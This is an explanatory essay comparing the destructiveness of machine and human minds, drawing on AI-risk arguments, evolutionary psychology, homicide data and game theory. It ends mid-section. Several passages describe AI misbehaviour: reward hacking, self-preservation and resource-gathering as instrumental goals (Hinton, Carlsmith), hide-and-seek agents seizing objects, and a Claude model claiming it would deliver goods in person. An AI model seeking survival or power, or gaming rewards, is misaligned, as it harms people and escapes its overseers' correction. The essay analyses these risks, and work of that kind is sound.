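# Would non-biological minds be less destructive than biological ones?

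## What is being compared when we ask whether machine minds would be less destructive?

Some thinkers expect machine minds to be less destructive than human ones because machines lack the hunger, fear and desire for status that evolved in animals. Others answer that a capable machine with a goal and rivals in its way has enough reason to do harm even without these urges.

In Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun take the hopeful view. They argue that intelligence provides the means to reach goals but doesn't determine what those goals are, and that the wish to dominate comes from natural selection, which AI never went through. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton takes the other side. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), he argues that any sufficiently intelligent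 agent able to set itself subgoals will work out that it has to survive to finish the job people gave it. His argument doesn't rely on a survival instinct, so he could accept everything Zador and LeCun believe about evolution and still disagree with them about machines.

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses language models to extract the arguments about AI risk from 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. Five speakers, in six chains of reasoning, held that AI without evolved drives has no motive to threaten anyone. Twelve speakers, in fourteen chains, held that a very capable system with the wrong goals would push humanity aside, often by protecting itself and gathering resources. When the researchers compared optimists' and pessimists' arguments about existential risk, about two thirds of the root disagreements concerned causes and forecasts, and only 11% concerned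 values. One podcast's guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the number of speakers who hold a position doesn't show whether it is correct. Still, evidence can shift disagreements about causes if both sides use their terms in the same way.

### The basic terms

*Destructive behaviour* is action that causes serious harm to others or to what they depend on, whether the agent wants the harm, accepts it as a means or ignores it. A man who poisons a well to kill his neighbour behaves destructively. So does a factory owner who knows that his waste reaches the well but keeps dumping it because that is cheap, or one who never asked where the pipe goes. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case in which a superintelligent system, one far beyond human ability, might end humanity because its preferences conflict with human existence, or might do so incidentally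 because it does not care. The definition is deliberately wide because malice is a small part of the worry, and counting only malice would make the question too easy to answer. Only four of the chains that Koçak and colleagues collected involve a hostile robot uprising like those in films.

The comparison between minds concerns only harm that follows from a mind's own choice of actions. It excludes harm that people do by using AI as a weapon, as they would a rifle, which has no inclinations of its own. Zador and LeCun themselves think that people will almost certainly weaponise AI.

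An *agent* is a system that chooses actions according to their expected results. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) takes ordinary planning as its model, as when somebody who wants to be in New York on Friday books a flight, checks when it leaves and gets up early to pack. Pulling a hand off a hot stove looks more like a reflex than a plan, and thermostats and forest fires do not plan at all. AlphaZero and MuZero, two game-playing programs, are agents because they work out where their moves will lead and choose accordingly. An agent need not have lasting ambitions, and may plan only once somebody gives it a task.

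An *evolved drive* is a motive that natural selection built into an organism. Thirst, for example, can make an animal walk for miles to find water. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) explains drives and sensations as stand-ins for natural selection. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison can kill it. Over many generations, selection removed the animals that kept swallowing such berries, and the survivors' descendants inherited the response.

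A *final goal* is what an agent pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because that helps with something else. For someone who takes a bus to visit a sick friend, the visit is a final goal and catching the bus is an instrumental one. If the friend came to them instead, they would have no reason to catch the bus. The two kinds of goal can be hard to tell apart from the outside. A contributor to the online discussion *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* argues that even among animals, dominance is often a way to win mates or a larger share of the food. If that is right, an agent might dominate others without valuing dominance for its own sake.

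### Three kinds of non-biological mind

A *non-biological mind* is any intelligent system that does not run on living tissue, and the term covers systems with very little in common. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude learned mostly from human writing. Other artificial agents learned without any human text, by trial and error in games and simulations or through a process that imitates evolution. An *upload*, which nobody has made, would be a working software copy of a particular human brain.

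| Human feature | AI trained largely on human writing | Agents trained or evolved without it | Uploads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living body to feed and protect | No | No | No |
| Drives inherited from biological evolution | No, though it has learned how creatures with drives talk and act | No; whatever the training rewards takes their place | Yes, copied with the brain |
| Human concepts, stories and moral ideas | Yes, from text | No | Yes, from the person's life |
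| Personal memories and attachments | No | No | Yes |
| Difficulty of copying and editing | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Chatbots are the hardest of these to place because of how developers train them. In pre-training, a language model works through an enormous quantity of human text, repeatedly predicting what comes next. The training procedure strengthens the connections that produce good predictions and weakens those that produce bad ones, until billions of adjustable numbers encode the regularities of human language and knowledge. Predicting well takes more than grammar. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue it well, a model has to represent what David wants and what Linda does not know. In post-training, developers give the model conversations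 between a user and an AI assistant and adjust it by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely and unrewarded behaviour less likely. The model becomes more likely to give helpful and accurate replies and less likely to give harmful ones. Heylighen notes that feedback alone could not teach a model everything it knows, because that would take far too many conversations. Reinforcement learning also has a characteristic fault called reward hacking, in which a system can find a loophole that earns the reward without doing what the developers meant.

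Heylighen concludes that such a system has "acquired preferences" and lacks "inherent values". It can apply the values it picked up, but its existence does not depend on them as an animal's life depends on finding water. That seems right but incomplete, because human writing contains much besides values. Marks and colleagues, who work at the AI company Anthropic, report that its model Claude, asked why humans crave sugar, wrote of "our ancestors" and "our bodies". Another Claude model, put in charge of a vending-machine business, told a customer that it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro has produced expressions of panic while playing *Pokémon*, and its reasoning tended to be worse when it did. Marks and colleagues favour the explanation that the model still simulates characters after post-training, and that it bases the assistant partly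 on people described in its training text. They are unsure how complete this account is, and none of it shows that the model feels anything. But a system without evolved drives can evidently sometimes behave as though it had them.

AlphaZero is a much clearer case of a machine without urges, because it learned by playing against itself and its training included nothing about revenge or mercy. An upload is the opposite case. It would carry over the fears, jealousies and affections of the person copied unless somebody edited them out, so it would help test whether destructiveness depends on biological tissue or on drives. The claim that machines have no urges is therefore safe for a board-game program, doubtful for a chatbot and false for a faithful upload, and anyone who argues from it has to say which kind of machine they mean.

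### Urges, means and conflict

Destruction can come from an urge, as when a drunk man throws a punch over an insult. It can also be a means to an end, as when a burglar breaks the window of a family he has nothing against. Finally, it can come from conflict between agents. For example, two farmers who share a stream in a dry year may both prefer to live in peace, but each has reason to dam the water before the other does. Either farmer alone on the stream would harm nobody, so the cause is not in either man's character.

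An experiment by the AI company OpenAI, which Carlsmith recounts, shows the last two occurring without the first. OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide and seek in an arena with movable blocks and ramps. It rewarded the hiders only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of the objects. The hiders walled themselves in with blocks, as a means of staying hidden. They also came into conflict with the seekers over the ramps, learning to lock away ramps they had no direct use for because the seekers could use them to get past the walls. The agents felt no hunger, fear or pride. However, this was a simple simulation in which nobody came to harm, and Carlsmith leaves open how much real planning went on. The designers also seem to have been looking for tool use in the first place.

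An agent without urges can still have goals, because a programmer, a user or a training reward can supply them. Which actions would serve a goal depends on the world, not on whether the agent is calm. If a stream holds too little water for two farmers, it still holds too little when both want it for dispassionate reasons. Carlsmith makes this complaint about the argument that people seek power only because evolution favoured it, noting that some versions never address the case for power as a means to other goals. That case rests on instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals favour the same means, such as staying in operation and gaining resources.

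Removing the other sources of destructiveness would not remove urges either. A creature with modest aims and no competitors can still lash out in rage. Removing urges would help, perhaps a great deal, if they account for most of the violence that people commit.

Researchers disagree sharply about how strong the other two sources are in machines. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, told Quanta Magazine that picturing an agent that grabs resources for any task misdescribes intelligence, since a person sent to fetch a cup of coffee does not try to accumulate the world's wealth. The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo went further, arguing that a system cares about surviving only if it has something like a body, whose parts depend on one another and can fail, so survival could never arise as a mere subgoal. If they are right, Hinton's argument fails for present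 systems. Their objections apply much less to the factory owner's kind of harm, which requires only a cheap method and indifference to who drinks the water, not a concern for survival or a hunger for power. Mitchell also warned that giving systems access to a bank account could be catastrophic "even if they're just role-playing" such urges.

### Inclination, power and occasions

"Less destructive" can mean less inclined to do harm, or it can mean doing less harm in total, and these come apart easily. As a rough guide:

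expected harm = inclination × power × occasions

Inclination is how likely the agent is to act harmfully on a given occasion, power is how much damage it does when it does so, and occasions are the number of opportunities it has to act harmfully.

Expected harm is the inclination to harm multiplied by the number of opportunities and the damage per act, so a machine less inclined to harm than a person could still do more of it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a person who could gain by harming someone does so once in 1,000 chances, and a machine does so once in 10,000. The person meets 1,000 such chances, while the machine, running in many copies, meets 100,000. If each harmful act does the same damage, the machine can be expected to do ten times as much harm, committing ten harmful acts to the person's one. To do no more harm than the person, the machine would have to be a hundred times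 less inclined to harm, or five hundred times less if each of its acts also did five times the damage.

Inclination is also hard to measure when there are many occasions to act on it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that developers typically test a model on hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in public use process billions a day. If a harmful response has probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in 100,000 (again an invented figure), a test of 1,000 queries has about a 1% chance of revealing the behaviour, but a million queries in ordinary use will almost certainly produce it.

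Machines probably don't fail independently of one another. A thousand people who receive the same insult will react in many different ways, but a thousand copies of one model will tend to react alike to the same input. This doesn't change the expected total harm, but it means that many failures happen at once, separated by long quiet periods.

Power distorts the comparison between human and machine minds because we observe only behaviour, which depends on power as well as inclination. Carlsmith observes that people often refrain from seeking power because their abilities roughly match those of their neighbours, the law constrains them and the effort is rarely worthwhile. Most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque, though few devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company. If an agent, human or machine, could not have done much damage, its harmless record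 is therefore weak evidence of how it would behave with much more power.

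## How much human violence comes from evolved drives?

How much harm a mind without urges would avoid depends partly on how much human violence comes from urges and how much comes from reasons a calm agent could share. Humans are the obvious test case because they commit both impulsive and planned violence.

### How selection can favour aggression

Natural selection can spread aggression if aggressive animals leave more surviving descendants than unaggressive ones. *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* (Bryon, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes aggression as a tool primates use to secure territory, food and mates. High status helps them get all three. *Hypotheses for the Evolution of Reduced Reactive Aggression* (Wrangham, 2019) notes that in most primate groups with several adult males, the top male wins his position by beating the others in one-on-one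 fights, and top males tend to father the largest share of the young.

The gamble of fighting differs between the sexes. An essay in Quillette (2018) gives the example of a young man who gets a woman pregnant and then dies in a war. Her family may still help raise his child, whereas a pregnant woman who went to fight would be risking much more. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fight kills half of those who join it and that each survivor goes on to have four children. A young man with no land or standing might expect one child if he stays at home. Fighting gives him two on average, so selection favours his willingness to fight. A woman who could expect three children without fighting would drop to two on average if she fought. An animal that gets angry when a rival takes its food behaves roughly as though it had weighed these odds, without needing to calculate them.

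Wilson and Daly used this reasoning in *Competitiveness, risk taking, and violence* (1985) to predict that people who take violent risks would mostly belong to the age and sex groups that faced the fiercest competition to reproduce during human evolution, and would mostly take those risks when their own prospects looked poor. They called this pattern "young male syndrome". They reviewed Detroit's homicidal conflicts from 1972 and found that the men involved tended to be young, single and out of work. Many of the fights were over status in front of other people.

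Their figures for the whole United States in 1975, which PsyPost's *The evolutionary psychology of mass shootings* (2015) recounts, show the same age group at risk. Ten-year-old boys and girls were equally likely to be murdered, but men in their twenties were six times as likely to be murdered as women. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) reported in its 2023 global study that men made up 90% of homicide suspects and 81% of victims, according to Global Issues' *Homicide a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* (2023). HEUNI's *Homicide and Gender*, an older factsheet from a European crime-research institute, found that men made up 95% of those convicted of homicide.

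Evolved drives may help determine who in a population kills, while conditions largely determine how many do. In *Killing the competition*, Daly and Wilson (1990) compared how often people killed unrelated members of their own sex in Canada, England and Wales, Chicago and Detroit. The pattern by age and sex was virtually identical in all four, which is what an inherited disposition would produce. Yet the rates ranged from 3.7 killings per million people a year in England and Wales to 216.3 in the place with the highest rate, about 58 times as many. Guns, poverty, policing and local feuds are likelier causes of that gap than differences in anger, so it would be a mistake to conclude that male drives cause 90% of killing. Even the influence of drives on who kills is uncertain, because the four English-speaking populations share a good deal of culture as well as biology.

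### Hot and cold aggression

*Reactive aggression* is a hot response to a threat or insult, as when a man hits a stranger for insulting his brother. *Proactive aggression* is planned for gain, as when a man waits in an alley to rob a shopkeeper of the day's takings. Wrangham (2018), in *Two types of aggression in human evolution*, argues that the two differ in their triggers, brain pathways and functions. He says that humans, like bonobos, the chimpanzee's closest relatives, are less prone to reactive aggression than chimpanzees are, but that humans and chimpanzees are both highly prone to proactive aggression. In an interview in The Ecologist, *The evolution of human aggression*, he said it is uncertain whether bonobos have any significant tendency to proactive aggression.

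In his 2019 paper, Wrangham estimates that aggressive conflict within groups is 100 to 1,000 times less frequent among humans than among wild chimpanzees and bonobos. But mobile hunter-gatherers and chimpanzees die in fighting between groups at rates of the same order of magnitude.

His explanation is that our ancestors domesticated themselves. Once they had language, weaker men could agree in secret to kill a violent bully, and over thousands of generations these executions removed the most hot-headed men and their potential descendants. Animal breeding shows that selection can reduce aggression. *Human Social Evolution* (Shilton, Breski and colleagues, 2020) describes a Soviet experiment, begun in 1959, in which Dmitri Belyaev, Lyudmila Trut and their colleagues put a gloved hand into the cages of young foxes and bred from the tamest tenth or so. Within several generations, most of the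 foxes welcomed human contact instead of showing fear or aggression as their ancestors had.

If Wrangham is right, planned killing made humans less irritable but left them able to plan killings, which weakens the case for expecting peace from removing rage alone. However, he says nobody knows how, or even whether, docility and proactive aggression are related, and he concedes that the date when language became good enough for conspiracies is speculative.

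Critics have attacked both the distinction and the comparison with apes. The psychologists Brad Bushman and Craig Anderson argued in 2001 that dividing human aggression into hostile and instrumental kinds, which is much the same distinction, had outlived its usefulness because one act can have several motives. A man who spends a month planning to burn down the house of someone who humiliated him is both furious and methodical. The objection seems correct for individual acts, and it matters when researchers try to count acts of each kind. But it doesn't rule out separate biological mechanisms for the two kinds. *Cold-Blooded and on Purpose*, a review of the biology of proactive aggression, acknowledges that the behaviours overlap but finds significant evidence that their hormonal, genetic and neural mechanisms are related yet separate.

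Shilton and colleagues doubt that humans domesticated themselves. They think our ancestors instead evolved emotional control, which lets people hold back anger or work themselves up to it as the situation and local norms require. On this account, humans still have a disposition to anger. *Honor in the Wild* points out that the self-control that reduces outbursts has also increased the human capacity for planned attacks.

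Studies disagree about whether bonobos are less aggressive than chimpanzees, although their gentle reputation supports the idea that selection can breed aggression out of an ape. Bryon and colleagues recorded 3,243 aggressive acts in nine zoo groups of chimpanzees and thirteen of bonobos and found no overall difference between the species, even when they counted only physical contact. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, whereas male and female bonobos were about equal. In one field study, male bonobos at Kokolopori in the Democratic Republic of the Congo attacked other animals about three times as often as male chimpanzees at Gombe in Tanzania. In another, male chimpanzees in Uganda made more physical attacks than male bonobos elsewhere in the Congo. The University of Minnesota's *The not-so-gentle bonobos*, an account of the Gombe and Kokolopori research, suggests that male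 chimpanzees have more to lose by fighting one another because they need allies to defend their territory. If so, the difference between those two groups would reflect incentives as much as temperament.

These findings are evidence against the view that bonobos are peaceful. They are weaker evidence against the distinction between scuffles and killing. No one has reported bonobos killing in coalitions or killing infants, as chimpanzees do, so an ape can evidently quarrel as often as a chimpanzee without being as deadly. However, the zoo comparison could not have detected the kind of violence in which chimpanzees differ most from bonobos, because zoo animals have regular meals and no neighbours to raid.

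Researchers also disagree about how far back human war goes. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky rejects the theory, defended by Wrangham, that war has deep evolutionary roots (Scientific American, *Chimp Guy Knocks Baboon Guy's Upbeat View of Human War*). If Sapolsky is right, war owes more to how people have lived in recent millennia than to evolved drives, so a mind without our ancestry would have less of an advantage.

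### Pinker's five sources of violence

The psychologist Steven Pinker sorts violence by motive in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). For each motive, one can then ask whether an agent without evolved emotions could act the same way.

| Source | A human example | Could an agent without evolved emotions do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Practical violence: harm as a means to an end | In 1781 the crew of the slave ship *Zong* threw more than 130 captives overboard, and the owners claimed on the insurance | Yes |
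| Dominance: the pursuit of rank, prestige or power | Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel in 1804 after a quarrel over insults | Yes, if rank brings something else it wants |
| Revenge: the urge to pay back a wrong | Two families keep killing each other's sons long after the first murder | Yes, if retaliation deters others |
| Sadism: pleasure in another's suffering | A guard goes on beating a prisoner who has already told him everything | No, unless its goal includes suffering |
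| Ideology: violence for the sake of a supposed greater good | The Khmer Rouge emptied Cambodia's cities and killed those it saw as enemies of its new society | Yes |

Practical violence carries over most easily to non-biological minds because it doesn't require hatred. People kill for insurance money or an inheritance even when they like the victim. Greed is itself an evolved drive, but money is useful for almost anything, so an agent with quite different aims could still want it.

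An agent without pride or anger would avoid a lot of the pointless killing that people commit over dominance and revenge, but it could still kill when that served its goals. Aaron Burr killed Alexander Hamilton in a duel over an insult. He gained nothing that a calm man would have wanted, and his political career was finished. An agent with no pride would have ignored the insult, though it might still fight for first place if that meant controlling the water supply. Similarly, anger drives people to avenge a wrong even when doing so ruins them, sometimes when no one else will ever know. A calm agent could punish whoever robs it to deter others, and would have no reason to continue once the punishment stopped working.

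The clearest benefit of lacking evolved emotions is the absence of sadism. An agent that takes no pleasure in others' suffering has no reason to cause suffering for its own sake. A programmer could give it that goal, but then the cruelty would come from the programmer.

Ideology is more worrying, because Pinker thinks the largest death tolls in history come from large numbers of people serving an ideology. He explains this partly by arithmetic. Somebody who believes that a perfect society will make everyone happy forever can justify any number of deaths to achieve it, and anyone who stands in the way of so much good seems proportionately wicked. Justifying the deaths requires only a goal of enormous value and a willingness to weigh lives against it. In practice, human ideologies also draw on resentment, fear of outsiders and loyalty to comrades, and without these a human leader would have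 trouble finding people to do the killing. An agent that could carry out its plans without recruiting anyone would not have that difficulty.

Counting the rows does not give an estimate of how much violence would remain, because sadism might account for few deaths and ideology for millions. Pinker's categories also overlap in any real massacre.

### Does dominance follow testosterone?

Zador and LeCun trace the wish to dominate to natural selection, and people often blame testosterone in particular. If testosterone produced this wish, a machine would lack it because it has no glands. Some animal evidence supports the hormonal explanation. In the mid-nineteenth century, the physiologist Arnold Berthold found that young cockerels whose testes he removed didn't develop normal aggression unless he transplanted a testis from another bird.

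The human evidence is much weaker. *Is testosterone linked to human aggression* (Geniole, Bird and colleagues, 2020) is a meta-analysis, which combines many published studies into one estimate. It uses the correlation coefficient *r*, which is 0 when two things have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise together perfectly. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals, which indicate how precise each estimate is.

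| Testosterone measure | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resting level | 0.054 (0.028 to 0.080) | 0.071 | 0.002 |
| Short-term change, for example during a contest | 0.108 (0.041 to 0.174) | 0.162 | 0.010 |
| Dose given by researchers | 0.046 (−0.015 to 0.108) | 0.055 | 0.012 |

Squaring *r* gives the share of variation in aggression associated with variation in testosterone. In men, that share is about 0.5% (0.071²) for resting levels and 2.6% for short-term changes. After one correction for missing studies, Geniole and colleagues obtained a slightly smaller correlation for short-term changes in men, 0.120. The correlation with resting levels was higher in samples that included criminal offenders (0.173) than in other samples (0.032).

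A correlation between testosterone and aggression can't show which causes the other, since a fight or a contest can itself raise testosterone. Experiments that give people testosterone address that problem. Their overall effect on aggression is not statistically distinguishable from zero, though they don't rule out a small effect. The pooled analysis had only thirteen estimates, from 1,051 people, and the experiments used different doses, delivery methods and delays. In some of them, a dose made men more aggressive only if they already scored high on dominance or impulsiveness, so the hormone may strengthen a disposition in some men without creating it.

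The meta-analysis only partly tests the claim about dominance. It measured aggression, but people also seek power through flattery, money, campaigning or being good at their jobs. It also compared adults with one another, or the same adults at different times, so it provides little evidence about how testosterone affected their brains and bodies earlier in life. Testosterone could help make men more violent than women and still explain little about which men are violent today. The evidence therefore leaves room for an evolved wish to dominate, but gives very little support to the idea that testosterone causes it.

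### How much killing is planned?

For non-biological minds, the question is how much of this violence could occur without anger or lust. Records of everyday homicide are too thin to give a reliable percentage. InDepthNews' *Homicide is a bigger killer than armed conflict and terrorism combined* explains that the UN office's data include at least one figure on killings linked to organised crime from only 66 countries, about 70% of them in Europe or the Americas. Finland, which keeps good crime records, lists roughly half of its homicides as of unknown type. Even a complete table of types would not be enough, because killings of the same type can have different motives. A gang member may shoot a rival to take over his street corner or because the rival laughed at him, and the police would record both killings as "gang-related".

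Most killing in war and mass murder is surely planned, at least by those who give the orders. Wrangham judges that proactive killing is typically more frequent than reactive killing in war, and the logistics make this plausible. Somebody has to raise an army, feed it for months and move it to the enemy, and no one stays in a rage for that long. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, organisers set up roadblocks and used the radio to direct killers to their victims.

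But many of the Rwandans who did the killing acted out of fear, under pressure from neighbours or in hope of getting the victims' land. A researcher who classified each death by the organiser's state of mind would therefore get a different percentage from one who classified it by the killer's. Bushman and Anderson's complaint about mixed motives applies here.

Planning also doesn't show that a killing owes nothing to evolved drives. A king may prepare a campaign for years because he wants glory, or because another king once humiliated his father. Without the pride there would have been no campaign to prepare. As a rough guide:

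share that could survive = planned share × share of planned killing whose aims don't depend on evolved drives

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of large-scale killing is planned. If nine tenths of the planned killing served aims that a calm agent could also have, such as control of a trade route, then 72% of all large-scale killing could still happen without evolved drives. If only a fifth did, the figure would be 16%. Archives can help historians estimate how much killing was planned, because armies and ministries keep records. They are much less useful for estimating how much of it served aims a calm agent could have, because that depends on rulers' motives, and rulers have good reason to describe a grudge as a matter of state.

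The formula also assumes that losing the drives changes nothing else. A mind that lost its anger might lose its empathy too, and then it could kill where an angry human would have stopped.

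## Does mortality make agents more destructive or less?

Some thinkers regard the fear of death as a leading cause of human violence. If they are right, a mind without that fear would be much less prone to violence. Mortality also matters even for an agent that fears nothing, because it limits how much future the agent has to gain or lose.

### Fighting to keep death out of mind

The anthropologist Ernest Becker argued in *The Denial of Death* (1973) that people know they will die and could not bear the knowledge without the protection their culture provides. A religion may promise an afterlife, and a nation or a cause that will outlast its members lets them feel part of something permanent. But these beliefs comfort people only while they seem true. A contented neighbour who worships another god is a sign that their beliefs might be false, so people fight him to protect their faith. Becker's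 idea also explains why somebody who dreads death might volunteer for a battle, because dying for a cause that will last can seem less final than living without one.

Terror management theory predicts that if beliefs protect people from the thought of death, reminding people of death should make them defend their beliefs more fiercely. *Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) describes an early experiment in which judges who had been thinking about their own death recommended especially high bonds for a prostitute. In-Mind's *Penetrating the Circle of Death* explains that, according to the theory, self-esteem also protects people from the thought of death. Israeli soldiers who took pride in their driving drove more dangerously in a simulator after thinking about death, presumably because they cared more at that moment about showing off than about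 safety.

*Terror Management and Aggression* (McGregor, Greenberg and colleagues, 1998) tested whether reminders of death could lead people to hurt someone. Participants wrote about either their own death or another topic. They then met a target who either had or had not disparaged their political views, and chose how much painfully hot sauce the target would have to eat. According to In-Mind, participants believed they were helping with product testing. They gave more sauce to a target who had disparaged their views only if they had first written about death.

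Giving someone hot sauce is far milder than killing people. But because the researchers chose which participants thought about death, differences in temperament or upbringing are unlikely to explain the result. The bigger problem is that reminders of death may not reliably affect people at all.

The Center for Open Science's *Many Labs 4* tested one of the theory's central findings, that thinking about death makes people defend their worldview more strongly. Some laboratories followed instructions that the project had developed with the original researchers, while others designed their own version, to test whether expert help mattered. Across 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 participants, people who had thought about death differed from those who had not by 0.07 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.03 to 0.17). An earlier meta-analysis by Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) had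 put the typical effect at about 0.8. The effect failed to appear with or without the original researchers' help.

Three of the theory's defenders, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski, replied in 2020 that the project had departed from its preregistered plan and might therefore have missed a real effect. This kind of complaint is fair, because researchers register plans so that they cannot choose their methods after seeing the data. In *A Bayesian Multiverse Analysis of Many Labs 4*, Haaf, Hoogeveen and colleagues (2020) therefore reanalysed the results in many ways, varying which studies they included and what they assumed beforehand. Most of the analyses gave evidence against the effect. In *Mortality salience effects fail to replicate in traditional and novel measures*, Sætrevik and Sjåstad looked for increased patriotism in 101 Norwegians and then in 784 Americans, and found it in neither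 group.

One part of the theory has done better. Rife and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, tested 3,447 people in 22 laboratories and found that reminders of death do bring death-related thoughts to mind, more so when researchers check immediately than when they wait. It is still doubtful that these thoughts lead people to defend their worldview, and the claim about aggression depends on that step.

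None of these projects repeated the hot sauce experiment, so its result could still be correct. Becker's claim could also be true even if the laboratory effect is not, because writing about death for a few minutes is very different from spending a lifetime avoiding the thought of it. But the laboratory experiments were the main evidence for his claim, and without them it is an interesting interpretation of history that nobody has found a good way to test.

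Even if the theory is right, the fear of death need not lead to war. *Destined to die but not to wage war* (2013), a review of research on the theory, argues that awareness of death can calm a conflict as well as inflame it. That makes sense because a person who clings harder to his values becomes more dangerous only if those values are dangerous. A reminder of death might make a devout pacifist more committed to pacifism. A mind without the fear of death would therefore lack one possible source of fanaticism, and perhaps also a source of devotion to peaceful ideals.

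### Short lives and violent neighbourhoods

People who don't expect to live long may take more risks, even if they never think about religion or nationhood. A young man who expects to die by forty has less reason to worry about a prison record and less time to earn respect gradually.

*Life expectancy, economic inequality, homicide, and reproductive timing in Chicago neighbourhoods* (Wilson and Daly, 1997) compares homicide rates with male life expectancy across one city. Between 1988 and 1993, the homicide rate in Chicago's most violent neighbourhood was more than 100 times the rate in its least violent. Male life expectancy at birth ranged from 54 to 77 years. Because homicides themselves lower life expectancy, Wilson and Daly excluded them when calculating it. Homicide rates were still strongly correlated with shorter male life expectancy. Adding economic inequality improved the prediction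 of homicide rates, but adding median household income did not.

The correlation doesn't prove that expecting a short life makes men violent. Violence may shorten lives even with murders excluded, for example if frightened people sleep badly, stop exercising outdoors or drink more. Heavy drinking or a local drug trade could also cause both early deaths and killings. And the study compared neighbourhoods. Nobody had asked the men who killed how long they thought they would live, so it can't show that they were the ones who expected to die young.

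*Economic Inequality, Life Expectancy, and Interpersonal Violence in London Neighborhoods* provides some further support. It found a strong link between short male life expectancy and violence in London, using both police records and ambulance records of assaults, so the result doesn't depend only on which crimes people report to the police. Female life expectancy did not predict violence. This makes bad hospitals or polluted air less likely explanations, because they should shorten women's lives too. The difference between the sexes also fits the idea that men gain more than women from dangerous competition, but it doesn't rule out other causes that affect mainly men, such as gangs or male drinking habits.

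The explanation doesn't depend entirely on the emotions of young men, because an agent with little future has little to lose whatever it feels. If the explanation is right, it therefore matters for non-biological minds.

### How a long future helps to keep the peace

Game theory makes this reasoning exact. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose whether to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 5 and the other gets 0. Cheating earns more points whatever the other player does, so two self-interested players who meet only once will both cheat and get 1 point each, although they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

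If two agents meet repeatedly, each can threaten to retaliate. Suppose both start by cooperating, but if either cheats, both cheat from then on. Whether the threat works depends on the *discount factor*, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much the next round counts compared with the present one. If δ is 0.9, for example, a payoff of 10 in the next round is worth 9 now.

A player who always cooperates gets 3 in every round, which is worth

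3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

A player who cheats gets 5 at once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least 0.5.

Mortality lowers a player's discount factor because a dead player collects nothing. Suppose a player would value the next round at 0.95 of the present one if it were sure to be alive. Its actual discount factor is 0.95 times its chance of surviving the round. All the figures here are invented.

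| Chance of dying each round | Discount factor | Value of cooperating | Value of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.95 × 0.50 = 0.475 | 5.7 | 5.9 | Cheat |
| 1% | 0.95 × 0.99 = 0.9405 | 50.4 | 20.8 | Cooperate |

The two players are equally patient and selfish, and neither feels fear. The short-lived one cheats because it will probably die before it can be punished.

The short-lived player only just prefers cheating. If cheating a cooperative partner yielded 4 instead of 5, a discount factor of one third would be enough for cooperation, and this player would cooperate too. A long future doesn't guarantee cooperation. If each player expects the other to cheat every time, neither can gain by cooperating alone, however long they live.

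Ordinary human mortality makes little difference to this calculation. A healthy forty-year-old in a rich country has well under a 1% chance of dying in the next year, so if each round lasts a year, most people are already in the second row. Abolishing death would raise the discount factor in that row only from 0.9405 to 0.95. A longer life would help much more where people expect to die soon, as soldiers do before an assault. In most dealings, an agent's patience matters more than whether it will eventually die.

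Non-biological minds do not necessarily have long futures. A company may replace an AI model within months, and a chatbot may never deal with the same person twice. If such a system cared only about what happened to itself, it could have as little reason to fear retaliation as a dying person. If it cared about a goal that its successors would continue to pursue, being replaced would matter much less. The relevant lifespan is therefore the period over which an agent's present actions can help or hinder its goals.

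### How a long future can reward an attack

A long future also increases the value of anything an agent can seize and keep. Suppose an agent loses 10 once by getting rid of a rival and gains 1 in every round without the rival, starting immediately. The gains are worth 1 / (1 − δ) in total.

For the short-lived player, with a discount factor of 0.475, the gain is worth about 1.9. It would lose 10 by attacking, so it leaves the rival alone. For the long-lived player, with a discount factor of 0.9405, the gain is worth about 17, so it attacks. In this example, an attack becomes worthwhile once the discount factor exceeds 0.9.

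Patience can make an immortal agent both a reliable partner and a dangerous rival. An agent that can wait a thousand years for its reward can also spend a century preparing to take someone else's land, so the ability to wait is not enough reason to expect immortal minds to be peaceful.

Whether a longer future favours attack depends on what the rival is worth alive. I have assumed that removing the rival gains the attacker 1 per round, after subtracting the value of lost trade. If trade were worth more than the rival's land, removing the rival would bring a loss every round, and a longer future would make the total loss bigger. Long-lived minds would therefore have stronger reasons than short-lived ones both to protect useful neighbours and to remove neighbours who were merely in the way. A long-lived agent would also have more to lose if it died in the attack, though backups could reduce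 that risk.

### Why patient agents may bargain harder

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, Fearon (1998) argues that a long future makes a mutually beneficial deal easier to keep but can make it harder to agree on the terms.

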